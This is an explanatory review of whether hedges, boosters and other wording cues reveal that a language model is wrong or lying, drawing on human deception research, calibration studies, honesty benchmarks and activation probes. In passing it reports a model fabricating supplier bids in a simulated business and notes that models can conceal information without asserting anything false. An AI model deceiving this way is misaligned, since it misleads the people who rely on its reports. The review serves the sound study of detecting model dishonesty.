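# Can a language model's word choice reveal that it is wrong or lying?

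## What is being asked, and how words are counted

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their prose is usually fluent whether or not it is true, so a reader who cannot check an answer has little to judge it by except the answer itself. Psychologists have long studied whether hedges, pronouns and other features of wording show that a person is unsure or lying, and researchers now look for similar signs in text from language models. A model can output a falsehood by mistake or while a better answer is available to it, and researchers look for signs of both.

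Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 exam questions and told them to say how sure they were. The paper gives "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" as an example of a confident mistake, since the capital is Dodoma. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told a model to be a staunch conspiracy theorist and asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. Its reply began "It's obvious that the government faked the Moon landing". When the same model answered as an ordinary assistant, it cited "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" that the landing was real.

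Both false answers open with an expression of certainty, but a detector would have to look for different things in them. In the Tanzania answer, it would look for a trace of uncertainty in the wording, though there may be none if the model gives Dar es Salaam every time. Uncertainty is not the problem in the Moon answer, because the model answers correctly once the role is removed. There, the detector would look for a trace of the difference between the model's answers with and without the role.

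### Errors, lies and beliefs

An error is a false output, whatever the model believes. A lie is a statement that contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to deceive. By these definitions, the Tanzania answer is an error, and the Moon answer is both an error and a lie.

The distinction between being wrong and lying follows *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty under pressure. It compares the statement a model makes under pressure, the model's belief, and the truth. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and honest when its statement matches its belief. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions. By these definitions, a lie can be true. Suppose a model always names Dar es Salaam when simply asked for the capital of Tanzania, but writes "Dodoma" when instructed to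 mislead a customer. Dodoma is the correct answer, but the model has lied because its statement contradicts its belief.

A model can also have no belief for its answer to contradict. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Ren and colleagues would not count any of them as a lie, because the model has no settled answer.

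Researchers disagree about whether role-played falsehoods are lies. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intent to make someone accept the statement, and they excluded obvious role-play from their test. Von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies because users meet the same false content either way. A reader who thinks an actor on stage is not lying will find the Moon example weak. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a case closer to ordinary business fraud, in which Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while running a simulated vending-machine company. Before classifying that as a lie, an investigator would still want to know whether the model, under neutral questioning, says that no such bids existed. The definition also leaves out some deception. Anthropic, which makes Claude, points out on its Alignment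 Science Blog that a lie detector scores only assertions, while a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

### Hedges, boosters and deception cues

A certainty marker is a word or phrase that expresses how sure the speaker is. A hedge lowers the speaker's commitment ("it might be Dodoma", "I think it's Dodoma"), and a booster raises it ("it's definitely Dodoma"). Hedges can be modal verbs ("might"), adverbs ("probably"), adjectives ("unlikely"), ordinary verbs ("appears to") or whole clauses ("it can be argued that"). Zhou and colleagues call hedges weakeners and boosters strengtheners. They collected 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from their models' output.

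Many sentences have no marker at all, and a model that writes one still conveys a fair amount of confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" got ratings between 45 and 65, and a sentence beginning "I'm positive that" got 85 to 95. A bare statement that a meeting took place in South Carolina got 70 to 85, closer to the booster than to the hedge.

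A deception cue is a feature of wording that is more or less common in lies than in honest statements. If liars used "I" less often than honest speakers, for instance, a low rate of "I" would be a deception cue. The definition concerns rates over many statements, so one sentence without an "I" does not prove that the speaker is lying. A deception cue does not have to involve certainty. Only a comparison of lies with honest statements can show whether hedges and boosters are deception cues.

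### Counting words

The standard tool for counting words in psychology is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC. It has over 100 built-in dictionaries, each a list of words and word stems that its developers associate with a psychological category. The program compares every word of a text with these lists and reports the matches for each list as a percentage of all words. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 words for positive emotion scores 5.0% in that category.

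Researchers also write their own lists. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, wanted to measure how assertively models explained their verdicts on personal disputes. Their hedge list has twelve entries: "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". Their booster list has seven: "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The score is

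net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) ÷ number of words.

Take an invented answer of two sentences and 25 words:

> The bridge probably opened in 1932, though it might have been 1931. Visitors may cross it on foot, and it is clearly visible from shore.

The hedge list matches "probably", "might" and "may". Three hedges in 25 words make 12 per 100 words. The booster list matches "clearly", so the net stance is 100 × (1 − 3) ÷ 25, or −8.

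A human reader would count two hedges, a rate of 8 per 100, because "Visitors may cross" grants permission and expresses no doubt. The reader would count no boosters, because "clearly visible" describes the view. The net stance is again −8, but only because the two mistakes in the earlier count cancel.

Other misreadings do not cancel out. "Smokers are more likely than non-smokers to develop lung cancer" is a firm statement about frequencies, but the count treats "likely" as a hedge. If a model writes that an auditor called the losses "possibly overstated", the doubt is the auditor's, but the count assigns it to the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not remove quotations because they found few in the short explanations they studied. Quotations would be a bigger problem in summaries of news articles or court papers.

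Negation is even harder to handle. "Not clearly a forgery" contains a booster but expresses caution. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore discard any match with "not", "never" or a similar word among the three words before it. This removes the false booster but doesn't record the caution. The rule can also discard a real hedge, such as "might" in "I do not know, it might be 1931", where "not" is three words earlier. Because "I do not know" isn't on the list, the sentence is left with no matches even though it expresses uncertainty.

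The two false answers about Tanzania and the Moon show the reverse problem. "I'm confident" and "It's obvious" are boosters, but the list includes only "obviously", not "confident" or "obvious", so both answers would score zero. A longer list would catch them, but it would also count words that aren't hedges or boosters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but found no true hedge among the 200 occurrences they read in their models' explanations. Lists also differ between studies. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses 65 expressions of certainty, including "must" and "always", and 70 hedging expressions, including "somewhat" and "reportedly". Rates based on different lists are barely comparable.

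LIWC's developers call it "a relatively crude instrument" and rely on long texts to make its errors matter less. "Mad" usually signals anger, so LIWC miscounts "mad for her", but an occasional mistake like this hardly matters in a long text. The developers advise some skepticism about results from texts under 25 to 50 words, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva exclude explanations under 20 words. The bridge answer is close to these limits, so one more or one fewer matching word changes its rate by four percentage points. Many answers to factual questions are even shorter.

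Counting more text also helps only when the miscounted words are spread evenly across right and wrong answers. Suppose a model's medical answers often use "may" for side effects that some patients get, and are also wrong more often than its other answers. "May" would then look like a sign of error when it only reflects the medical topic, and counting more text would make the false pattern look more solid. Hunter and Grant, who study LIWC for forensic work, describe a related tension between reliability and validity. A program gives the same count every time, but it can still count the wrong thing.

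Some researchers have people or other models read the text. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had a language model pick out the uncertainty markers and compared the results with their own annotation of 300 samples. Of the markers the model reported, 97% were correct, and it missed none. Human raters need clear instructions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two raters sort the same answers into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement was 0.498 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

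### Confidence, calibration and probes

Even a perfect word count has to be compared with a standard, and here that standard is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model says it is "90% sure" of a hundred answers and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The standard is looser for words than for numbers, but answers with "definitely" should at least be right more often than answers with "perhaps".

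Internal confidence is how sure a model is, measured by something other than its wording, usually how much its repeated answers to one question agree. Liu and Cohan take a sentence from a model's answer, have the model answer the same question several more times, and use another model to judge which new answers contradict the sentence. The confidence score is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it, so if two of ten do, the score is 0.8. In the example of Kalai's birthday, the model gave three dates, each without a hedge. If the first date is the sentence and the other two are the new answers, the score is 0. A high score doesn't prove that the sentence is true, since a model can repeat the same misconception every time.

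A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers label statements as honest or dishonest, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart by their activations. A probe could in principle detect a lie that doesn't affect the wording, but it may instead learn some other difference between the groups. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and found that many tracked whether a response followed instructions, or how probable its text was, instead of whether it was true.

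### Why a real association can make a weak alarm

Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case, such as a wrong answer, a higher score than a randomly chosen good case, such as a right answer. Ties count half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

The figure does not reflect how common bad cases are, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Hedges appear in 40% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones.

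| | Hedge | No hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Of the 175 answers with a hedge, 40 (23%) are wrong, compared with 60 (about 7%) of the 825 without one, so a hedged answer is roughly three times as likely to be wrong. But a reader who checks only the hedged answers will find that 135 of them are correct and will miss 60 of the 100 errors. The AUROC is 0.625.

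Real figures can be weaker than those in the invented example. Sadi and colleagues gave five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the AUROC was 0.56. Hedging still looks like a much better warning sign than in the invented example, since 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong. That share is high because the models made so many errors on these questions that even 40.2% of their unhedged answers were wrong. If a model hedged at the same two rates but got only 10% of its answers wrong, about 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong.

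### Three comparisons

Experiments compare a model's wording with its accuracy, its internal confidence or its honesty, and each comparison needs different evidence. Researchers need an answer key to measure accuracy, but they can measure internal confidence without one by asking the model the same question repeatedly. To measure honesty, they compare the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question.

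Success in one comparison does not guarantee success in the others. Liu and Cohan note that a model might use "perhaps" very differently from a human speaker, even for answers it repeats almost every time, and still use it consistently. Someone who knew the habit could then infer the model's internal confidence from the word. Another model might hedge exactly when its repeated answers disagreed, so its wording would match its internal confidence perfectly. But if it wrongly answered Dar es Salaam on every attempt, it would do so without a hedge. Neither model's hedges would help with the Moon landing example, where the goal is to find a difference between the model's wording in the role and out of it.

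## What word choice reveals about human liars and unsure speakers

Psychologists have examined how people's wording relates to their honesty and to their accuracy, mostly in separate studies. To study honesty, they have people tell both lies and truths, and look for differences in the wording. To study accuracy, they ask honest people questions that some of them cannot answer, and check whether wrong answers contain more signs of doubt than right ones.

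### Why a lie might be worded differently

A liar can use the same words as an honest speaker, so a deception cue needs a reason why lying would change the wording. Most of the cues that researchers count are based on four explanations of why it would.

One idea is that liars distance themselves from their lies. If they are uneasy about claiming something false as their own experience, they should use fewer first-person pronouns, for example by saying "the door was locked" instead of "I locked the door."

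Another explanation is cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. A liar has to invent a story and avoid contradicting it, which leaves less attention for the wording. Liars should therefore use simpler language, with shorter sentences and fewer words such as "but", "except" and "without". LIWC classes these as exclusive words because they separate what belongs in an account from what does not. Liars should also use more simple verbs of motion, such as "walk" and "go", because these are easy to string together.

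Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed Reality Monitoring in 1981 as a theory of memory. According to the theory, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than memories of imagined ones, which contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Applied to lying, the theory predicts that a made-up story will have fewer sensory and contextual details than a true one, and more words about thinking.

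The verifiability approach is based on the different strategies of honest people and liars. Honest people want others to confirm their account, so they mention things that someone could check. Liars also want to seem forthcoming, but they avoid checkable details, which could expose them. Someone with a real alibi might say, "I paid by card at the bakery on Mill Street and talked to the owner." A liar might offer just as much detail about the smell of the bread and the weather, which nobody can check later. A detail counts as verifiable if someone could check it, even if nobody has. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, describe detail in general as the most widely accepted and best-supported deception cue.

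None of these explanations clearly predicts how lying affects certainty markers. A liar might hedge to avoid commitment, or use boosters to persuade. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reproduces a standard list of cues in which lies contain more "possibly" and "maybe", and also more "definitely" and "absolutely". Both could be true of the same lies, but listing both makes it easy to explain almost any result afterwards. A net stance score, which subtracts hedges from boosters, could miss the change if both rose together.

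### Five experiments with students

*Lying Words* (2003), by Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, is the best-known test of these ideas with a word counter. It covers 568 texts from 287 students in five studies. In three studies, each student argued for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, speaking on video, typing or writing by hand. In the fourth, students described people they liked and disliked, both honestly and as if their feelings were reversed. In the fifth, a mock theft, half the students took a dollar bill from a book and half only looked around the room. All of them then denied the theft to an interrogator.

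The researchers used a statistical model to select, from 29 LIWC categories, the ones that best separated lies from truths. To test whether the cues would transfer, they built an equation from four studies and used it to classify the texts in the fifth. Effect sizes in the table below are Cohen's d, the difference between the average rates in truths and lies divided by the spread between texts. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means truth-tellers used the words more. The last column gives the share of texts that the equation from the other four studies classified correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

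| Study | "I", "me", "my" | "but", "except", "without" | Negative emotion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, on video | 0.31 | 0.40 | −0.19 | 59% |
| Abortion, typed | 0.85 | 1.23 | −0.27 | 59% |
| Abortion, handwritten | 0.75 | 0.91 | −0.42 | 67% |
| Feelings about friends | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Mock theft | −0.24 | 0.30 | −0.33 | 48% |

In the typed and handwritten abortion essays, lies and truths differ greatly on two of the predicted cues. The descriptions of friends show neither difference, and negative emotion words are more common in the truths. In the mock theft, the liars said "I" more often than the honest students. The equations did no better than chance on the descriptions of friends or the mock theft.

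Newman and colleagues also report higher figures, 61% over all five studies and 67% on abortion. Those come from a general equation tested on the same texts it was fitted to, which tends to overstate accuracy. Weighting the table's last column by the number of texts gives about 58% overall and 61% on abortion. The abortion figure is still better than that of the human judges, who read the 400 abortion texts and got 52% right. The judges erred mainly by believing false texts, accepting 71% of them as sincere.

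Two of the 29 categories resembled hedges and boosters. LIWC's "tentative" list included "maybe", "perhaps" and "guess", and its "certainty" list included "always" and "never". None of the equations used either category. The selection method adds a category only if it improves an equation that already contains the categories chosen so far, so it could have left out a category that differed only slightly between liars and truth-tellers. But if liars had hedged much more or much less than truth-tellers across these topics, the "tentative" category would probably have appeared in at least one equation.

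### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can show whether a cue holds across topics and methods. The standard meta-analysis of deception cues, published by Bella DePaulo and colleagues in 2003, covered 158 verbal and nonverbal cues. Overall, liars were less forthcoming, less convincing and more tense than truth-tellers, but most individual cues were only weakly related to lying. For self-references, the 12 estimates ranged from −0.91 to 0.86, and their combined effect was 0.01, which is practically zero.

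Newman and colleagues argue that this average is not very informative because the 12 studies measured different things. Some counted words such as "I" and "my", while others counted how often the speaker was the main subject of a sentence. This is a fair objection to the figure of 0.01, but it does not explain why liars used more first-person words in some of the team's own studies and fewer in others, even though the same software counted the words each time.

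DePaulo and colleagues' results on uncertainty also conflict. Liars' words and voices struck observers as more uncertain, yet liars used slightly fewer tentative constructions. Both results can be right, because an observer can hear doubt in a wavering voice or halting delivery without a single "maybe". A transcript would preserve only the tentative constructions, and the difference there is the opposite of what most people would expect.

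*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 79 cues that software had counted in 44 studies. Lies showed more signs of cognitive load, more negative emotion, more distancing and fewer sensory words, as the theories predict. They also contained fewer references to thinking, the reverse of what Reality Monitoring predicts. Liars were not more uncertain than truth-tellers. The effects varied with the type of event, the liar's motivation, how interactive the conversation was and several other conditions.

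The overall effect was small. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, put it at 0.26 and translate it into the accuracy of a detector that uses one cue. If lies and truths are equally common, the formula is

accuracy = Φ(g ÷ 2),

where g is the effect size (a close relative of Cohen's d) and Φ gives the share of a normal bell curve below a given point. An effect of 0.26 corresponds to 55.2% accuracy. For the verifiability approach, whose effect is 0.49, the figure is 59.7%. Even an effect that psychologists would call medium therefore leaves a detector wrong about two times in five.

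Some predictions have also failed in particular settings. *On lying and being lied to*, an analysis of 242 transcripts of typed conversations, found that liars wrote more than truth-tellers and used more sensory words, contrary to what Reality Monitoring predicts. They did use fewer words about themselves, as distancing predicts. Motivated liars avoided causal terms, such as "because", while unmotivated liars tended to use more negations. The lies may have been longer and more vivid because a liar in a conversation can see whether the other person is convinced and add details when needed.

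The true differences between liars and truth-tellers may be smaller than the published ones. If several small studies test a cue that barely differs between the two groups, some will find a large difference by chance. Those studies are more likely to be published, so the average published result will be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* simulated this process and concluded that many reported deception cues may be greatly inflated by publication bias, small numbers of estimates and weak statistical power.

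### Human judges

People who try to spot lies without training or special aids do only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people detect lies poorly mainly because the real cues are weak. It compared the behavior that makes people seem deceptive with the behavior that actually accompanies lying, and the two overlapped substantially. Teaching people a better list of cues would therefore help less than one might hope.

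Markowitz and Levine ran a similar test with language models as the judges. They gave four models the main writings on seven theories of deception, including the verifiability approach, and let them consult the texts before judging 700 human statements. The theories didn't improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The choice of theory did affect how often the models judged a statement truthful, which was 32.2% of the time with the verifiability approach and 88.1% with a theory that treats honesty as the normal state of communication.

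### Classifiers that combine many cues

A machine-learning classifier learns from labeled lies and truths which combination of words separates them, so it does not have to rely on one cue or on a theory. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work on human lies and pooled the results of 3,653 models trained or tested on 97 datasets. On data with equal numbers of lies and truths, mean accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

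This is far above the 54% of unaided judges and close to what people achieve with structured methods. Coders who score statements by hand for Reality Monitoring and similar criteria reach about 70%. Interviewers who make lying more demanding get 71%, against 56% for standard interviews. Loconte and colleagues take the agreement between such different methods as a sign that accuracy tops out at 70–75%. Language models have not raised that limit. Large ones, mostly prompted without special training, did slightly worse than simple statistical classifiers, while smaller ones trained for the task did a few points better.

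The average combines results of very different quality. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In about a quarter, the researchers inferred which statements were lies from indirect evidence, sometimes from the impressions of human raters, who can hardly tell lies from truths. A classifier trained on those impressions may learn what people find suspicious. Predicted accuracy was also lower for laboratory and other offline experiments (62.0%) than for online ones (80.5%). Loconte and colleagues suggest that larger online datasets may explain part of this gap.

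A classifier can also succeed by learning something other than deception. In the field's most reused corpus, the genuine hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a classifier may detect differences between the two groups of writers instead of lying. Labels can also be wrong for individual statements. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines 14 English deception corpora, including one from the online game Mafia. The Mafia corpus labels everything a player writes in a game by the player's secret role, so even a deceptive player's true remarks are labeled deceptive.

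Such shortcuts should fail on new data, and they often do. Velutharambath and Klinger trained classifiers on one corpus, tested them on the others, and found that success rarely carried over from one domain to another. Loconte and colleagues report an average loss of 4.7 percentage points on a separate dataset, but they also cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance. For example, a classifier trained to recognize false opinions failed on false statements about people's plans. Researchers had tested only 23.96% of the models on independent data.

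Even a detector with 74.4% accuracy will raise many false alarms when lies are rare. If it is equally accurate on lies and truths and 10% of statements are lies, only about a quarter of the statements it flags will be lies. Loconte and colleagues found a related problem when 90% of the texts in a dataset belonged to one class. The average predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% that labeling every text with the more common class would achieve.

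### Whether text contains a usable signal

Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of the reported success in detecting lies comes from how researchers collected the texts. For their own study, they defined deception as arguing for something the writer doesn't believe, whether or not it is true, so that the lies and truths would differ only in the writer's belief.

In the first collection, German speakers wrote arguments for statements such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", then reported whether they believed them. Writing a persuasive argument may change the writer's mind, and the reported belief would then be the wrong label for the text. In the later German and English collections, participants therefore began by choosing the statement they believed most strongly from a set of ten, confirming the choice and explaining their reasons. They then argued once for the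 statement and once for its opposite, in random order. Participants were told that convincing arguments would earn a bonus and that the texts would appear in a public forum.

The three collections contain 2,803 texts. None of the measured cues, which included pronouns, emotion words, sentence length and LIWC's psychological categories, had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any collection. Classifiers trained on these cues scored near chance, and so did language models trained on the texts themselves. On an older corpus of opinions about topics such as abortion and euthanasia, the same methods scored 0.7 to 0.8, where guessing scores about 0.5.

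The older corpora did contain significant cues, but not always the same ones. LIWC's summary score for how authentic a text sounds was higher for truths in two collections of opinions, but higher for lies in a collection of everyday statements and another about people's plans for the coming week. Lies had more varied vocabulary than truths in three of the four older corpora, although the theories associate varied vocabulary with honesty. Anyone using either cue to detect lies would need to know what kind of lie to expect.

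One reply to the claim that text contains no usable signal is statistical. The average effect in the meta-analysis of computer-counted cues was 0.26, which is a correlation of only about 0.13. Velutharambath and colleagues applied a strict correction for testing many cues at once, so a real cue of that size could narrowly miss significance. But the correction cannot explain why the classifiers failed, because they could combine weak cues even if none was significant on its own.

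A more serious reply is that an argument about watermelon seeds is a poor test of the theories. Reality Monitoring compares memories of real and imagined events, but these participants didn't have to describe an event. The verifiability approach applies to liars who might be caught, and someone making a false argument about digestion has no alibi to protect. Repeating a familiar misconception also isn't obviously harder than defending the truth, especially when honest participants are trying hard to persuade too. The results are strong evidence against a style of lying that appears whenever people write what they don't believe, but much weaker evidence about lies in a suspect's alibi.

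The stakes were also low, despite the bonus and the promised audience. Liars who face prison may show more signs of lying, but researchers can rarely verify what they say. Researchers label court transcripts using evidence and verdicts, which can be wrong, so the labels for realistic lies tend to be less reliable.

Loconte and colleagues are more optimistic despite similar problems. They argue that classifiers are still the best available method because unaided human judgment is worse and hand coding is slow. They want researchers to pool their data across languages, topics and types of lie, and train one large model on all of it. Such a model should be able to find a common signal if there is one. But the reversals between corpora suggest that it might instead learn separate cues for each setting, which would help only where someone had already collected lies of the same kind.

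### Unsure speakers

Unlike liars, who want to hide what they really believe, honest speakers who are unsure usually want the listener to know it. Answering "Dodoma, I think" tells the listener that the answer may be wrong, and protects the speaker's reputation if it is.

In *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993), Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark asked people 40 factual questions in a conversational style. For each question, people also rated their feeling of knowing, which is the sense of having the answer in memory even when it does not come to mind. When the feeling was weaker, people took longer to answer and were more likely to use hedges such as "I guess", to say "uh" or "um", and to end on a rising tone. When they had no answer, people with a weak feeling of knowing said "I don't know" quickly, while those with a stronger one searched longer before giving up.

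In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams repeated the experiment and played the recorded answers to other people. Slow answers and rising intonation made listeners think that the speaker was less likely to know. Signs of doubt therefore communicate how confident the speaker is, and they help identify wrong answers only as far as that confidence is justified.

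In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (2019), Philip Gustafsson, Torun Lindholm and Fredrik Jönsson showed people a film of a staged crime and interviewed them about it. They counted signs of effort in each answer, including pauses, fillers such as "um", and hedges. Wrong answers contained more of these signs than correct ones. The witnesses were also more confident when they were right, and the signs of effort accounted for part of that relationship. Cognitive load theories of lying also point to mental effort, but here the effort comes from searching for a weak memory. An honest witness struggling to remember could therefore sound like someone inventing a story.

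People's writing can also carry information about their accuracy. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Shi Zong, Alan Ritter and Eduard Hovy studied geopolitical predictions from the website Good Judgment Open and earnings forecasts by financial analysts. They measured uncertainty, readability and emotion in the text that accompanied the forecasts, and showed that a model could predict a person's forecasting skill from language alone. The model's prediction is about the forecaster, and it draws on much more than hedges. A skilled forecaster may often write "probably" because the future is uncertain, in which case the word reflects good judgment rather than a likely mistake.

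On this evidence, certainty markers track human accuracy better than human honesty, though the studies use different measures, so the size of the difference is unknown. When people answer from memory, signs of doubt are consistently linked to lower accuracy, and there is good reason to expect this. Tentative words were slightly rarer in lies in one meta-analysis and no more common in another, and they did not help Newman and colleagues' equations distinguish lies from truth. The difference is clearest in speech, where pauses, fillers and intonation accompany hedges. Writers can remove the pauses and the "um", and can choose whether to keep "I think".

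## Hedges and certainty words in a model's answers

People who answer from memory tend to hedge more when they are wrong. Researchers test whether language models do the same by asking them questions with known answers and comparing how often answers with different hedges and certainty words are correct. Zhou and colleagues did this between June and November 2023, so their counts come from models that are now several generations old.

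### Markers in the answers of 2023 models

The study covered nine models: three from OpenAI, including GPT-4, three sizes of LLaMA-2 and three versions of Claude. Each model answered 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, under 49 different prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of the answers had a certainty marker. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when it asked the model to express its certainty.

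Boosters were more common than hedges. Averaged over the prompts that asked for reasoning, certainty or both, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Six of the nine models used boosters significantly more often than hedges, while two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used hedges more often.

Answers with a booster were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. Answers with boosters were therefore more accurate, but the boosters were far too strong for answers that were wrong almost half the time. Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a booster. These figures imply that the models got roughly 45% of all answers right. Hedges were more informative than boosters, because accuracy was about 13 points below that average with a hedge and only about 8 points above it with a booster.

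Some of this difference may come from pooling the nine models. If the smaller models hedge more and make more mistakes, hedged answers will be wrong more often overall, even if no single model hedges more when it is wrong. Calculating the accuracy of each marker separately for each model would remove this effect.

### The accuracy behind each word

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, made that calculation. They define the marker confidence of a word or phrase as the accuracy of all the answers in which a model uses it:

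Conf(W, D, M) = (1 ÷ |Q_W|) × Σ I(q).

Here Q_W is the set of questions in dataset D that model M answers with marker W, and |Q_W| is the number of those questions. I(q) is 1 if the answer to question q is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Marker confidence doesn't depend on what the marker means to people, so even "perhaps" could have a high value. But it is useful to a reader only if it stays about the same on new questions.

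In an invented example, a model answers practice questions about medicine, then new questions about medicine and about law. The table shows how many of the answers that contain each marker are right.

| | "probably" | "certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, practice questions | 28 of 40 (70%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Medicine, new questions | 15 of 20 (75%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Law | 9 of 20 (45%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

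The marker confidences from the practice questions are 0.70 and 0.85. Each is off by 5 percentage points on the new medical questions and by 25 on the law questions, so someone who relied on the medical figures would trust the legal answers far too much. "Certainly" is still the safer of the two words in both fields.

Liu and colleagues tested the stability of both the percentages and the order. They prompted seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models from the Qwen family, to use certainty markers when answering questions from seven datasets, which covered subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and law. The marker confidences differed from actual accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on questions from a different dataset.

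The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and those numbers were off by 16.6 points. Marker confidence was more accurate than the stated numbers within a dataset for six of the seven models, but less accurate across datasets for six of the seven, with a different model as the exception in each case.

The small error within a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model gets 80% of a dataset right and its markers are distributed at random. Every marker then has a confidence of about 0.80, which predicts accuracy on new questions almost perfectly, but a reader can't use the markers to tell which answers are wrong. A marker is useful only if its accuracy also differs from that of other markers.

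The differences were modest. Liu and colleagues measured them with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.20 for markers that appeared at least 10 times in a dataset and 0.12 for those that appeared at least 100 times. For GPT-4o's most common markers, it was 0.07. If those markers had an average accuracy of 80%, their accuracy would typically differ from that average by only about 6 points.

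The paper also objects that markers with a confidence below 10% appeared in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. This objection is less convincing, because most of the questions were multiple choice. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so even a perfect marker of ignorance would have a confidence of about 25%.

The order of the markers also changed from one dataset to another. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). It averaged 0.21 between datasets, and even the best model reached only 0.37. Rare markers can change places by chance, but the average was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers that appeared at least 100 times.

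Much of the variation comes from how hard the datasets are. When a model did better on one dataset than on another, the accuracy of its individual markers usually rose too, with an average correlation of 0.76. Similarly, both words in the invented example lose 25 points on the law questions. To learn much from "probably", a reader would need to know how good the model is at that kind of question.

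More accurate models used their markers more consistently. The correlation between a model's overall accuracy and the variation in its markers across datasets was −0.88, but this is a rough estimate because it is based on only seven models.

### The internal confidence behind each word

A model can use hedges and boosters consistently and still often be wrong. If it is sure of a misconception, a booster correctly conveys its confidence, but the wrong answer lowers the booster's marker confidence. Liu and Cohan, a separate team at Yale, therefore replaced accuracy with internal confidence, which depends on how often a model's repeated answers contradict its original one.

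They call the result marker internal confidence, or MIC. It is the average internal confidence of all the sentences in which a model uses a marker:

MIC = (1 ÷ S) × Σ conf(s),

where S is the number of sentences with the marker and conf(s) is the internal confidence of sentence s. If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the MIC of "likely" is 0.7. Sentences without a hedge get a MIC of their own, as if the absence of a hedge were another marker.

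The study, from May 2026, covers 13 models and 11 datasets, with 20 repeated answers for each question. Its main measure is the average difference between a marker's MIC, calculated on one set of questions, and the internal confidence of each new sentence that contains the marker. For GPT-5, this difference was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. It was larger across datasets for all 13 models, though only slightly for some.

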